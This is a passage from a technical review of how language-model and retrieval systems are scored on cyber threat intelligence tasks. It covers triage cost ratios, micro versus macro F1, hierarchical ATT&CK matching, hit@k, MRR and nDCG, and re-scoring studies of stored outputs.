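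For triage, the critics have the stronger case, because a reader who has both error rates can plug in the local prevalence and the local cost of each kind of error. The average cost per alert is p × (1 − r) × Cm + (1 − p) × f × Cf, where p is the prevalence of attacks, r is recall, f is the false-positive rate, and Cm and Cf are the costs of a miss and a false alarm. The options are again the voting system and GPT-4o-mini from *Toward Autonomous SOC Operations*, plus the two programs that never read the alert. If the error rates hold in both queues, the option with the lowest average cost depends on how many false alarms cost as much as one miss.

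| Cheapest choice | Miss-to-false-alarm cost ratio, 40% prevalence | Miss-to-false-alarm cost ratio, 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss everything | Under 0.25 | Under 17 |
| Voting system | 0.25 to 0.59 | 17 to 39 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.59 to 6.1 | 39 to 403 |
| Escalate everything | Over 6.1 | Over 403 |

At Chowdhury and Tanvir's ratio, which counts a miss as ten false alarms, neither system is worth running in either queue. Escalating every entry would give a lower weighted error total on the test set as published, and ignoring every entry would do so at 1% prevalence. A team that counts a miss as 100 false alarms, with 1% attacks, should choose GPT-4o-mini, although it has the lower F1 at that prevalence.

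## Scoring sets of indicators and attack techniques

A threat report can have a hundred correct answers, whereas an alert has one. The evaluator has to combine many partly correct lists into one number, and the choice made at each step can change the score by more than the gap between two competing models.

### One long list and two short ones

Suppose three reports contain 1, 10 and 100 reference indicators. A model finds all of them in the first two reports and 20 of the 100 in the third, and returns no false positives.

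| Score | 1 indicator | 10 indicators | 100 indicators | Mean of the three reports | All items pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| F1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| Jaccard overlap | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Exact set match | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | – |

Micro recall is 31 / 111 = 0.28, the share of all the indicators in these reports that the model found. A team filling a blocklist needs this figure. Macro recall, averaged over the three reports, is 0.73, and it is more useful to an analyst who opens one report at a time and wants to know how complete its list is likely to be.

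The third report holds 90% of the indicators, so it dominates the micro average. A second model that found all 100 indicators in that report and none of the other 11 would have a micro recall of 0.90 and a macro recall of 0.33, which reverses the ranking. Very long lists are often appendices of file hashes that a simple pattern search could extract, and a micro average dominated by them is weak evidence that the model understood any prose. The macro average is instead sensitive to very short reports. If the first model missed the single indicator in the shortest report, its macro recall would fall from 0.73 to 0.40, while its micro recall would fall by less than 0.01.

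"Macro F1" can also mean two calculations. One takes the mean of the reports' F1 scores, here 0.78. The other averages precision (1.00) and recall (0.73) first and then takes their harmonic mean, which gives 0.85. *CTI2TTP* gives the formula for the mean of F1 scores. On its 150-report benchmark, GPT-4o with a plain prompt has an average precision of 63.0%, an average recall of 52.8% and an F1 of 44.2%. With a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, precision is 69.9%, recall is 50.7% and F1 is 58.0%, which is 14 points higher. If F1 were calculated from the averaged precision and recall, the scores would be 57.4% and 58.8%, and the advantage would almost disappear. The mean of F1 scores is lower for the plain prompt because reports with high precision and low recall, or the reverse, have low F1 scores.

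### Jaccard overlap and exact match

Jaccard overlap is the number of items that the two lists share, divided by the number that appear in either:

Jaccard = TP / (TP + FP + FN) = F1 / (2 − F1)

The model that read the Copper Heron report returned three correct indicators and two false ones and missed one, so its Jaccard overlap is 3 / 6 = 0.50 and its F1 is 0.67. An F1 of 0.90 corresponds to a Jaccard overlap of 0.82. On a single report, the two scores always rank outputs in the same order.

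Mean F1 and mean Jaccard over several reports can rank models differently, because Jaccard is further below F1 for a middling list than for a very good one. Suppose two reports each contain five items to extract. Model A gets one report exactly right and returns only false items for the other. Model B returns five items for each report, three of them correct. Mean F1 is 0.50 for A and 0.60 for B, while mean Jaccard is 0.50 for A and 0.43 for B.

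Exact set match gives 1 if the returned set is identical to the reference set and 0 otherwise. A model that finds each item with an independent probability of 0.95 and never returns a false one would get a ten-item list completely right 60% of the time and a 100-item list 0.6% of the time. The score for long lists therefore mostly reflects their length. Exact match makes more sense for short sets that go straight into an automated system without human review, where one wrong entry causes trouble.

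### What counts as one item

Suppose a report mentions 203.0.113.47 ten times and 198.51.100.12 once, and a model finds only the first address. Its recall is 10 / 11 = 0.91 if the evaluator counts mentions and 1 / 2 = 0.50 if the evaluator counts unique addresses. *Time for aCTIon* (2023), a paper on extracting structured data from threat reports, argues for counting unique items because an analyst wants the malware's name once, however often the report repeats it. A firewall also needs each address only once.

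The same choice arises with techniques, since a report may describe one technique in several sentences. Ryan, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports*, scored every sentence separately. They took 2,076 sentences from 83 reports on The DFIR Report, a site that publishes detailed accounts of intrusions, and labelled them with 114 of ATT&CK's 211 techniques. They tested seven open-weight models, with 8 to 236 billion parameters, in 53 configurations, and the best micro F1 was 0.22.

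Published F1 scores for earlier extraction tools run from 0.79 to 0.97. Ryan and colleagues attribute the gap between these scores and 0.22 to differences in method, including that the earlier tools were scored on whole reports. If five sentences describe PowerShell and the model recognises one of them, recall is 0.20 by sentence and 1.00 by report. The earlier tools also covered only the 50 most common techniques and were trained on ATT&CK's own descriptions. The seven models date from 2024 and 2025, so 0.22 is also a poor guide to what current models can do.

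In *Beyond Single Reports*, Haque, Hamer and colleagues (2026) pool the techniques that a method finds in each report on a campaign. Their 90 reports cover SolarWinds, XZ Utils and Log4j. The median F1 of eight language-model methods was 60.1%, against 47.7% in earlier single-report tests. For 15 fine-tuned classifiers, it fell from 59.3% to 41.5%. The single-report figures come from different datasets, so neither change isolates the effect of pooling. Pooling can only add items to a method's list, so recall against a fixed reference list can't fall, but every report's false positives stay in. On Log4j, the best-performing method missed 6 techniques and listed 24 false ones.

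### Reports with nothing to find

Some reports contain no indicators or techniques. Recall is then undefined (0 / 0), and so is precision if the model correctly returns nothing. A micro average still works because it pools counts across reports, and an empty report can only add false positives. A per-report average needs a rule for scoring empty reports.

*Minerva* (Alam, Piplai and colleagues, 2026), a project that trains models on threat-intelligence tasks, scores a set of labels 1 if both the predicted and correct lists are empty, 0 if only one of them is, and by the usual F1 otherwise. The rule is reasonable, but it can reward doing nothing. In the data from Ryan and colleagues, 795 of the 2,076 sentences describe no technique, so a program that never returned anything would average 0.38 over sentences under this rule, although its micro F1 would be zero. If the evaluator treats unparseable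 answers as empty, a model that crashes on one of those 795 sentences scores the same as one that correctly returns an empty list. The rule also gives a score of 0 whether a model lists one false technique or fifty for a report that contains none.

Leaving empty reports out avoids the problem but makes precision look better than it will be in use. Haque and colleagues kept only reports with at least one technique. Suppose a model returns eight correct techniques and two false ones for each of ten such reports, so its precision is 0.80. A real feed might also contain 30 product announcements and opinion pieces. If the model extracted two false techniques from each of them, its precision would fall to 0.50. Low prevalence reduces precision in alert triage in the same way.

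### Rare techniques

A macro average can also run over techniques instead of reports. Papers call both results macro F1, so a reader can't tell from the name alone whether rare techniques or short reports get extra weight.

Macro averaging can give rare techniques much more weight. In the dataset from Ryan and colleagues, the most common technique appears 229 times, and 27 techniques appear exactly once. Those 27 make up 1.3% of the labels but 24% of a macro average over the 114 techniques. DeepSeek-V2.5 has the highest micro F1, at 0.22, followed by Llama 3.1 70B at 0.21. On macro F1, Llama scores 0.15 and DeepSeek 0.14. Ryan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that Llama performs more consistently across common and rare techniques. That may be so, but recognising one technique that occurs in a single sentence can add up to 1/114, or 0.009, to macro F1, which is nearly the whole gap.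 Ryan and colleagues chose micro F1 as their main score because it reflects how much of the material a model covers.

The mean also depends on which techniques it includes. The models could answer with any of 211 techniques. If the 0.15 is a mean over the 114 in the reference labels, counting the other 97 as zeros would lower it to 0.08, even with the same predictions.

*CTI2TTP* gives enough detail to compare the two macro averages on one set of outputs. Its benchmark covers 125 techniques, 66 of which occur in fewer than five of the 150 reports.

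| Average F1 on the 150 reports | CTI2TTP | GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Over reports | 87.4% | 58.0% |
| Over 22 frequent techniques (more than 20 reports) | 92.2% | 62.5% |
| Over 37 medium techniques (5 to 20 reports) | 89.6% | 49.0% |
| Over 66 rare techniques (fewer than 5 reports) | 72.6% | 30.8% |
| Over all 125 techniques, combining the three rows above | 81.1% | 41.8% |

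The system scores six points lower when averaged over techniques, and the plain reasoning prompt scores 16 points lower. The first row is more relevant to a team that mainly wants the usual techniques from each report. The row for rare techniques is more relevant to a team hunting for unusual behaviour, although each of its 66 F1 scores is based on at most four reports.

Neither frequency nor equal weighting reflects what defenders do with a technique. Haque and colleagues therefore map each technique to the security controls that protect against it and count the controls a method would have led a team to adopt. If two techniques call for the same control, a method that finds only one of them still leads the team to adopt that control. For SolarWinds, the best methods recovered 27 of 35 controls, or 77.1%. Haque and colleagues define this "coverage" as matched controls divided by matched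 plus unnecessary ones, which is precision. But their published percentages are matched controls divided by all required controls, which is recall, so a method that recommended every control in the catalogue would score 100%.

### Is T1059 a correct answer for T1059.001?

T1059 is the use of any command or scripting interpreter, and T1059.001 is the use of PowerShell. The reference techniques for the Copper Heron report are T1566.001, T1059.001 and T1105. Suppose model A returns T1566, T1059 and T1105. The first two are correct but less specific than the reference. Model B returns T1566.002, T1059.003 and T1105. Its first two codes mean that the victims received a malicious link instead of an attachment and that the attackers used the Windows command shell instead of PowerShell.

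| Rule | F1 of model A (too general) | F1 of model B (wrong variants) |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers must be identical | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Half credit if the parent matches | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Hierarchical F1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Compare parents only | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Hierarchical F1 adds the parent of every sub-technique to both lists and then calculates F1 as usual. The reference list grows to five identifiers. Model A's list still has three, all in the reference, so its F1 is 6 / 8. Model B's list grows to five, of which three match, so its F1 is 6 / 10. Of the four rules, only this one distinguishes a vague answer from a wrong one.

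Alam and colleagues use half credit to reward single-technique answers during training, because public sources label the same behaviour at different levels of detail. The rule also gives half a point for the wrong sub-technique of the right technique, such as T1059.003 when the correct answer is T1059.001. They require an exact match when they report benchmark results.

Parent-only scoring is the most common choice among the 2026 studies here. *CTI2TTP* and Ryan and colleagues use it, as does *Modeling Semantic Ambiguity* (Meng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for telling similar techniques apart. In one of that paper's test sets, 34.7% of the sub-techniques have a single example, which makes macro F1 unstable. Meng, Jiang and colleagues also consider sub-techniques the easier part, since a simple baseline reached a macro F1 of 81% on one dataset and 71% on the other.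 Those figures show that a parent-only score hides a fair number of errors, which matter to someone writing a detection rule for PowerShell but hardly affect a count of how often attackers use scripts.

A hierarchical metric can also give credit for the right tactic, the attacker's goal to which a technique belongs. Ryan and colleagues note that this would raise their scores, and cite Haque and colleagues as finding that 33.3% of misclassifications involve techniques with the same tactic. That figure is 5 of 15 false positives in the SolarWinds campaign, and it measures whether the techniques' official descriptions are similar, not whether they share a tactic. The share of false positives with the same tactic as the nearest correct technique was 40% for SolarWinds, 50% for XZ Utils and 79% for Log4j. Tactic credit would thus give partial credit to a large share of wrong answers, even though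 the defences against two techniques with the same tactic can be quite different. A technique can also belong to several tactics. Scheduled tasks, for example, serve execution, persistence and privilege escalation, so the evaluator must decide whether one shared tactic is enough for credit.

### Moving along the precision-recall curve

CTI2TTP breaks a report into single attacker actions and finds the sentences that support each one. It proposes five candidate techniques per action, and another model call scores each candidate from 0 to 1 against the sentences and ATT&CK's definition of the technique. The system keeps candidates that score at least 0.7. Because it stores the scores, the evaluators could try other thresholds without running the model again. With GPT-4o, the averages over the 150 reports translate roughly as follows.

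| Threshold | Precision | Recall | For a report with ten techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.525 or lower | 63–72% | Over 98% | 10 found, 4 to 6 false |
| 0.7 | 82% | 96% | 9 or 10 found, 2 false |
| Above 0.75 | Over 90% | Over 75% | 8 or 9 found, 1 false |

F1 peaks at a threshold of 0.7, but a team can choose a different one. *CTI2TTP* recommends low thresholds for alert triage and high ones for automated responses. The advice on triage is a guess, because the benchmark contains reports but no alerts.

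The share of candidates that pass a given threshold also depends on the model. At 0.7, 38.5% of candidates pass with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 15.7% with GPT-4o-mini. Gemini's recall is 94% and its precision 47%, and its F1 of 61.6% is below the 68.0% that the same model gets from a single reasoning prompt. Raising the threshold to 0.85 lifts the pipeline's F1 to 70.9%, above the single prompt. The evaluators found that threshold by looking at the test results, so 70.9% is probably slightly too high. Still, a comparison at one shared threshold partly measures how high each model's scores tend to be.

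### Comparing published scores

In *SoK*, a systematic review of technique extraction, Büchel, Paladini and colleagues (2025) judged 40 published approaches "largely incomparable". The papers used their own datasets and different lists of techniques, often did not release their code, and tuned their systems by hand. Büchel and colleagues therefore rebuilt the 16 basic components of these systems and tested them on two public datasets, TRAM2 and AnnoCTR.

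Büchel and colleagues found that the best approach depends on how many techniques are possible answers. Most papers use closed-set tests, in which the evaluator knows in advance which techniques can occur. Language models and fine-tuned classifiers did best in these tests. In an open-set test, any technique in ATT&CK may appear. As they enlarged the set of possible answers on AnnoCTR, an older rule-based approach that searches for key words and phrases overtook both. They also found a level of performance that no approach exceeded. Haque and colleagues, who reran 29 of the methods on their campaigns, give the best single-report F1 in the Büchel review as 72.5%.

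Later work confirms that scores transfer poorly between datasets. TTPXHunter, a fine-tuned classifier, has a macro F1 of 0.883 on sentences like those it was trained on, but Meng, Jiang and colleagues measured 0.313 on sentences that experts labelled in real reports. TTPDrill, a rule-based tool with a published F1 of 0.82, scores 0.07 and 0.02 on the two datasets in *CTI2TTP*. The dataset can change the score greatly even when the model, prompt and averaging stay the same. GPT-4o with the reasoning prompt gets 58.0% on the 150 full reports and 13.0% on TRAM-Clean, a relabelled set of 21 reports from the older TRAM collection.

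The labels may be part of what limits scores. Büchel and colleagues blame small datasets and ambiguous definitions more than weak models. They give the example of malware that writes itself into a Windows registry key so that it starts at every login. This fits T1547.001 (registry run keys), but it also changes the registry, which is T1112, and one sentence may not show which technique the annotator had in mind. Meng, Jiang and colleagues report that two human annotators who listed the techniques in the same AnnoCTR documents reached an F1 of only 54% against each other. A model that scores much higher than that on such labels may have learned one annotator's habits.

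## Top-k hit ratio and other ranking metrics for indicator retrieval

An extraction score covers everything a model returns from a report. A search over a threat database can return thousands of records, but an analyst reads only the first few, so retrieval scores cover only the first k results. Some also depend on the order of those results.

### Five scores for one ranked list

Suppose an analyst searches for "indicators for Tidewrack", and the database holds four valid records: the download domain, the two addresses and the file hash. The system ranks one of the addresses second and the hash fourth. The other three results in its top five belong to unrelated attacks.

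| Score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hit@5 | 1 if any of the first five results is relevant, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Precision@5 | Relevant results in the first five / 5 | 2 / 5 = 0.40 |
| Recall@5 | Relevant results in the first five / all relevant records | 2 / 4 = 0.50 |
| Reciprocal rank | 1 / position of the first relevant result | 1 / 2 = 0.50 |
| nDCG@5 | Discounted gain / best possible discounted gain | 1.06 / 2.56 = 0.41 |

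Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average reciprocal rank over all queries. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) scores each relevant result 1 / log₂(position + 1), so a result lower down the list counts for less. Here the address scores 0.63 and the hash 0.43, for a total of 1.06. A perfect list would put the four valid records first and score 1 + 0.63 + 0.50 + 0.43 = 2.56.

If the system had put the same two records first and second, hit@5, precision@5 and recall@5 would not change, but the reciprocal rank would rise to 1.00 and nDCG to 0.64. Reciprocal rank uses only the first relevant result, while nDCG counts all the relevant results. nDCG can also use several grades of relevance, such as two points for a server that attackers control and one for a hacked website that they used briefly. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) recommends nDCG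 for such cases. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents found by a search.

Two systems can tie on hit@k and still retrieve different amounts of evidence. *AuditKIT* (2026), which presents a toolkit for evaluating language models, compares two keyword-search methods, BM25 and TF-IDF, on six general-knowledge questions. Each question comes with ten paragraphs, two of which contain the necessary facts. Both methods have a hit@3 of 0.833 and an MRR of 0.750, but BM25 found nine of the twelve useful paragraphs and TF-IDF found seven. Recall@3 is therefore 0.750 for BM25 and 0.583 for TF-IDF, and nDCG@3 is 0.704 and 0.602. Six questions are too few to rank the methods, but they do show how coarse hit@3 is, since putting the ten paragraphs in random order would score 0.53 on average.

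Several scores reported together are much more informative than one. *From Detection to Response* (2026), on a system that detects network intrusions and writes advice on stopping them, reports a precision@5 of 0.91, a recall@5 of 0.84 and an MRR of 0.87 on 33 queries. The first two scores imply that four or five of the five returned passages were usually relevant, and that the collection held five or six relevant passages per query.

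### Queries with one right answer and queries with many

Some security queries have a single correct answer, such as which CVE identifier (the catalogue number of a publicly known vulnerability) matches a vendor's notice. For these queries, recall@k is either 0 or 1 and always equals hit@k. Precision@k is that value divided by k, so it adds nothing. MRR and nDCG also measure the position of the correct answer. A correct CVE in fifth place scores 0.20 on MRR and 0.39 on nDCG.

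Lupinacci, Blefari and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK*, tested models on this kind of query. They ran 347 scripts that each carry out one attack technique on a Linux machine, recorded the operating system's low-level events, and asked models for a ranked list of techniques. The best model that ran on the researchers' own hardware had the right technique in its first five guesses for 231 of the scripts (66.57%). This figure is both the hit rate and the recall, because each script has only one correct technique.

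Hit rate and recall can differ when a query has several correct answers. For *SMSI*, a system that plans defences for medical and industrial equipment, Radaideh and Khreis (2026) matched CVEs to the ATT&CK techniques they make possible. Their reference data has 806 mappings for 419 CVEs, nearly two per CVE, and they report hit rate and "true Recall@K" separately. The language model Gemma-4 26B put a correct technique first for 51.8% of the CVEs. If every mapping counts equally, those 217 correct guesses give a recall of only 27%.

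Indicator queries, such as the ransomware query Meng and colleagues use to illustrate hit@k, have many valid answers. A well-documented family might have 40 valid indicators in the database. If only one of the first five results is valid, hit@5 is 1, precision@5 is 0.20 and recall@5 is 1/40 = 0.025. Even if all five were valid, recall@5 would be only 0.125. R-precision avoids this ceiling by setting k to the number of valid indicators, here 40.

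A query can also have no right answer, for example when the database holds nothing on the malware. Hit@k is then 0 whether the system returns ten irrelevant addresses or correctly returns nothing. An evaluator needs a separate score for how often a system returns nothing for such queries.

### How k changes the score

If each returned item has a 0.2 probability of being valid, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of k items is valid is 1 − 0.8ᵏ.

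| k | Hit@k | Expected precision@k | Invalid items per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.20 | 8 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 16 |

The system is equally poor in every row, and hit@k rises only because a longer list gives it more chances. In practice, a search engine tends to do well on famous malware and badly on obscure malware. Valid items therefore cluster in the results for some queries, and hit@k would probably rise more slowly than this.

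GPT-5.1's hit@10 of 92.7 on CyberTeam's playbook task could correspond to a precision@10 anywhere from 0.09 to 0.93, because each successful query may have returned from one to ten relevant results.

The choice of k can also change which system scores higher. Radaideh and Khreis tested search models, including two versions of ATTACK-BERT, a model for comparing security texts, on 45 CVEs. The version they had trained further on their own data ranked a correct technique first for two CVEs, and the original did so for one. The original found a correct technique in the top 5 for 12 CVEs, against 7 for the further-trained version, and in the top 10 for 16, against 12. The original also had the higher MRR, 0.136 to 0.117. An evaluator who reported only hit@1 would have concluded from a difference of one CVE that the extra training helped.

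*Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2026) reports MRR and recall at 3, 5 and 10 because its classifier suggests techniques for an analyst to confirm. The simplest rule is to set k to the number of results someone will actually read. If a program takes the first 50 results instead, k should be 50.

The mix of queries matters as much as k. *HackerSignal* (2026) tests retrieval of documents that share a CVE with the query, scored by MRR within the first ten results. BM25 scores 0.901 on queries from GitHub's security advisories and 0.134 on queries from ExploitDB, an archive of attack code. BGE, a search model that compares meanings, and a hybrid method have almost the same overall MRR, 0.714 and 0.711, but on ExploitDB queries BGE scores 0.463 and the hybrid 0.289. The hybrid is slightly ahead on GitHub advisories. A team that mostly searches for exploit code would learn little from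 the overall average.

### Blocklists and expired indicators

Many teams copy indicators straight into a blocklist, a list of addresses and domains that the firewall refuses to contact. Suppose a team queries 50 ransomware families and blocks the first ten results for each, and one result in five is valid. Hit@10 would be about 0.89, a high score, even though 400 of the 500 blocklist entries would be invalid. Some of those entries will be harmless, but others may be a customer's mail server or an address that thousands of ordinary websites share. Attackers can also keep using every valid indicator that the search did not return. The team therefore needs precision and recall over everything it loads into the firewall.

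An indicator can be in the reference list and still be out of date. Iklody, Wagener and colleagues (2018), in *Decaying Indicators of Compromise*, point out that once the owners of hacked machines clean them up, attackers move to other machines or change their methods. They added a scoring model to MISP, an open-source platform for sharing threat intelligence, which uses the information shared with an indicator to estimate whether it is still valid. Tostes, Ventura and colleagues (2023), in *Learning When to Say Goodbye*, compared ways of ageing indicators on more than a year of traffic from a real network. They found that deleting indicators after a fixed time is worthwhile only when the cost of missing an attack is low enough relative to the cost of monitoring.

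Hit@k can hide the fact that indicators are out of date. If four of ten returned addresses match an old report but attackers still use only one of the four, precision@10 is 0.40 against the report and 0.10 against current use, while hit@10 is 1 in both cases. CyberTeam's retrieval module stores each document's date and can filter by it, but the hit@k formula doesn't include dates.

An evaluator has to decide what the indicators are for before marking them relevant. When an analyst is searching last year's logs for an old break-in, expired addresses are the right results, so it would be wrong to count only addresses that attackers were using on the date of the query. *Operationalizing Cyber Threat Intelligence with GraphRAG* (2026), on a system that writes plans for finding intruders, handles the issue in the output. The system's prompt requires the model to label the list of indicators "Fragile",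 rely mainly on detecting the attackers' behaviour, and analyse what happens when they switch to new addresses.

### How CyberTeam and CyLens count hits

CyberTeam's ransomware query is only an illustration. None of the benchmark's three hit@k tasks requires a model to find indicators, so its published hit ratios don't directly measure how well models find them.

An LLM judge decides each hit, so one mistaken match anywhere in the list can turn a miss into a hit. If the judge wrongly accepted 2% of irrelevant items, a list of ten irrelevant items would score a hit 18% of the time. A judge makes some sense for playbooks, which can describe the same action in different words. For addresses and hashes, a program that normalises the spelling and compares strings would be cheaper and more reliable.

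Meng and colleagues also asked three security analysts to accept or reject outputs. For playbooks and advisories, the analysts' acceptance rates for GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-32B are within two points of hit@10. But for patching tools, the analysts accepted only 84.6% of GPT-5.1's outputs, against a hit@10 of 98.2, and 61.2% of Qwen3-32B's, against 83.6. This may be because an analyst judges the whole list of suggested tools, while hit@10 requires only one of them to be right.

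*CYLENS* (Liu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of language models trained on 271,570 threat reports. One of its tests gives the model a threat report and asks for the ten most relevant CVE or CWE identifiers (CWE is a catalogue of types of software weakness). The model writes the identifiers itself instead of searching for them, and an answer counts as a hit if at least one of the ten is correct. There are more than 200,000 CVEs and about 900 CWEs, so if only one identifier were correct, ten random guesses would succeed 0.005% of the time for CVEs and about 1% for CWEs. Always listing the ten most common weaknesses would score far better than 1% and would be a useful baseline for the CWE test.

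In a harder test, models must find other CVEs that are related to the threat in the report or occur alongside it. The largest CyLens model has a hit@10 of 77.5, against 8.1 for OpenAI's o1 and 3.5 for GPT-4o, both now old models. When the models first had to name the CVEs in the report, the scores rose to 81.2, 25.4 and 11.6. The choice of metric can't explain such a large gap. But a threat can have many related CVEs, and hit@10 measures only how often the model found at least one. The test leaves out newly disclosed threats because their lists of related CVEs are still incomplete.

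Hit@10 gives no credit for a near miss. In one example, the report describes a flaw in the Apache web server whose correct identifier is CVE-2021-42013. CyLens returned CVE-2023-25690, a different flaw in the same server, while o1 and DeepSeek-R1 returned CVEs unrelated to Apache. Liu, Jang and colleagues consider the CyLens answer highly relevant, and they separately measure how often a model gets the right product and the right category of threat. Distinguishing near misses from unrelated answers is useful to an analyst trying to understand the attack, but not to an administrator, who would install the wrong patch either way.

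### Retrieval scores and answer scores

In many tools the analyst never sees the ranked list, because a language model reads it and writes an answer. *CTIConnect* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for such tools with 1,860 expert-checked questions. The questions draw on CVE, CWE, ATT&CK, the CAPEC catalogue of attack patterns, and reports from 35 sources. They fall into nine tasks of three types: linking entries in different catalogues, naming the techniques or weaknesses that a passage describes, and combining several reports about the same attacker, malware or campaign.

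Cheng and colleagues compared plain search, which looks for text similar to the question, with a search method designed for each type of task. For linking, a model rewrites the question in the vocabulary of the target catalogue. For passages, the system splits the text into single actions and searches for each one. For reports, it matches the different names that security companies give to the same group. The table shows results for GPT-4o. Answers are scored by F1 for the first two types and by an LLM judge for the third.

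| Type of task | Search | Hit rate | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking catalogue entries | Plain | 0.845 | 0.677 |
| | Designed for the task | 0.985 | 0.977 |
| Naming techniques or weaknesses | Plain | 0.790 | 0.610 |
| | Designed for the task | 0.890 | 0.655 |
| Combining reports | Plain | 0.733 | 0.533 |
| | Designed for the task | 0.763 | 0.573 |

For linking, the hit rate rose by 14 points and the answer score by 30. With plain search, the right entry was in fourth place on average, near the end of the usual five results, so the model had to pick it out from several similar entries. Hit rate counts fourth place the same as first, whereas MRR would have shown the low ranking. For naming techniques and weaknesses, the hit rate rose by 10 points and the answer score by less than five. A passage can describe several techniques, and finding one is enough for a hit, but F1 also depends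 on finding the others.

Retrieval can make answers worse even when the hit rate looks decent. GPT-5's F1 for naming attack techniques was 0.83 without search, 0.74 with plain search and 0.90 with the method designed for the task. Cheng and colleagues explain that each wrong entry in the search results tends to become a wrong item in the answer. Precision@k, unlike hit rate, penalizes wrong entries.

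The answer score is a poor measure of the search. On 100 selected questions, when the search returned the right evidence, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 reached an F1 of 89%, while two much smaller models reached 61%. When the search returned the wrong evidence, GPT-5 still scored 42% from what it had learned in training. A developer who looked only at the answer score could not tell whether to fix the search or replace the model.

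Retrieval scores can also be weak predictors of answer quality outside security. *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026) found that recall@5 alone explained only 8.5% of the variation in answer F1 on HotpotQA, a general-knowledge question set. Even when the search found every necessary paragraph, trimming the text to fit the model's input limit removed the answer for 27% of questions. Checking whether the answer was still in the trimmed text raised the explained variation to 25.7%.

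*ANN Search* (2026) reports that answer quality hardly changed as recall fell from 1.0 to 0.4, with BERTScore varying by at most 1.2% on three sets of questions. This result is weaker than it sounds because recall there means the share of the mathematically closest passages that a faster, approximate search also finds, and a slightly more distant passage may be just as useful. BERTScore could also miss a wrong detail in an answer.

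However, *Beyond Relevance* (2026) finds that retrieval scores reliably predict answer quality when the scores count how many of the necessary facts the retrieved documents contain, especially if the search and the answer have the same goal. The link can weaken in systems that search in several rounds. Counting facts is closer to recall@k than to hit@k, so this finding supports retrieval scores in general, but not hit@k for queries with many answers.

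### When one good lead is enough

Hit@k works best when a person reads a short list and needs only one item from it. An analyst who has one valid domain for a ransomware family can look up who registered it, which addresses it has pointed to and which machines in the company have contacted it. Those searches may turn up the family's other 39 indicators. If the other four results in the top five are invalid, the analyst loses a few minutes checking them. Recall@5 is only 0.025 in this case, which understates how useful the system was.

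This argument depends on the analyst being able to recognise the valid item and check the others quickly. If each check takes five minutes, an analyst working down the list takes five minutes to find a valid item in first place and 50 minutes to find one in tenth place, although hit@10 is 1 either way. MRR would be higher for the first list, so evaluators should report it alongside hit@k when checks are slow.

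## Re-scoring studies of fixed model outputs

A published score depends on both what the model wrote and how the evaluator marked it, and a results table doesn't separate their effects. In a re-scoring study, the evaluator marks the same outputs again under a different rule, so any change in the score comes from the marking.

In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) contrast re-scoring with re-generation, in which the evaluator changes the prompt or the model's settings and collects new outputs. Re-generation adds noise because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. When Hakim and Song ran one extraction pipeline on GPT-4o through two different services, the F1 scores differed by 0.016. Re-scoring stored outputs avoids this noise if the scoring program is deterministic. Hakim and Song's program at first paired statements in an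 order that varied from run to run, which changed F1 by up to 0.0012 on identical files.

### One statement under several rules

In the earlier example, the model returns "APT29, uses, Cobalt Strike" where the reference has "APT29, deployed, Cobalt Strike Beacon". (Beacon is the part of Cobalt Strike that runs on the victim's machine.) The statements don't match under exact matching because only their subjects agree, while their relations and objects differ.

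Hakim and Song's overlap rule puts both names in lower case and drops any leading "the" or "a". Two names then match if they are identical, one contains the other, or they share at least half the words of the shorter name. "Cobalt Strike Beacon" contains "Cobalt Strike", so the objects match.

Their program translates every relation into one of 12 labels before comparing. The statements match if "deployed" becomes "uses", but not if it becomes "delivers", the label for planting a payload. A relaxed version of the rule also treats some different labels as compatible. Under that version, the catch-all "related to" is compatible with every specific label, so the statements would match if "deployed" became "related to".

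| Rule | Names | Relations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Identical | Identical | No match |
| Overlap | May overlap | Same label | Match if "deployed" becomes "uses" |
| Relaxed overlap | May overlap | Compatible labels | Match if "deployed" becomes "uses" or "related to" |
| Subject and object only | May overlap | Ignored | Match |
| Embedding | Similarity above a threshold | Any of the above | Depends on the threshold |

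An embedding rule counts two names as a match if the cosine similarity of their embeddings exceeds a threshold. Two tool names with a similarity of 0.75 would match at a threshold of 0.60 but not at 0.80. The similarity also depends on which embedding model the evaluator uses.

Some evaluators use a model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. Its verdict can depend on the order of the sentences, since deploying Beacon implies using Cobalt Strike, but using Cobalt Strike doesn't imply deploying Beacon.

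The relaxed rule also accepts reversed statements. It gives credit for either "Tidewrack, attributed to, Copper Heron" or "Copper Heron, drops, Tidewrack", which describe much the same fact. This is sensible here, but the rule could also give credit to a model that confused an attacker with a victim.

### Ten systems under eight rules

Hakim and Song could reimplement five of the twelve published scoring rules: exact matching of entity names, exact matching with partial credit, word overlap measured by ROUGE, an embedding threshold of 0.6, and an LLM judge with a written rubric.

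For their main experiment, Hakim and Song re-scored the outputs of ten systems on the same 50 reports under eight rules. All ten systems had run on the same underlying language model. The outputs came from *GRID*, in which Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to extract statements from security articles and released the outputs of the systems they compared.

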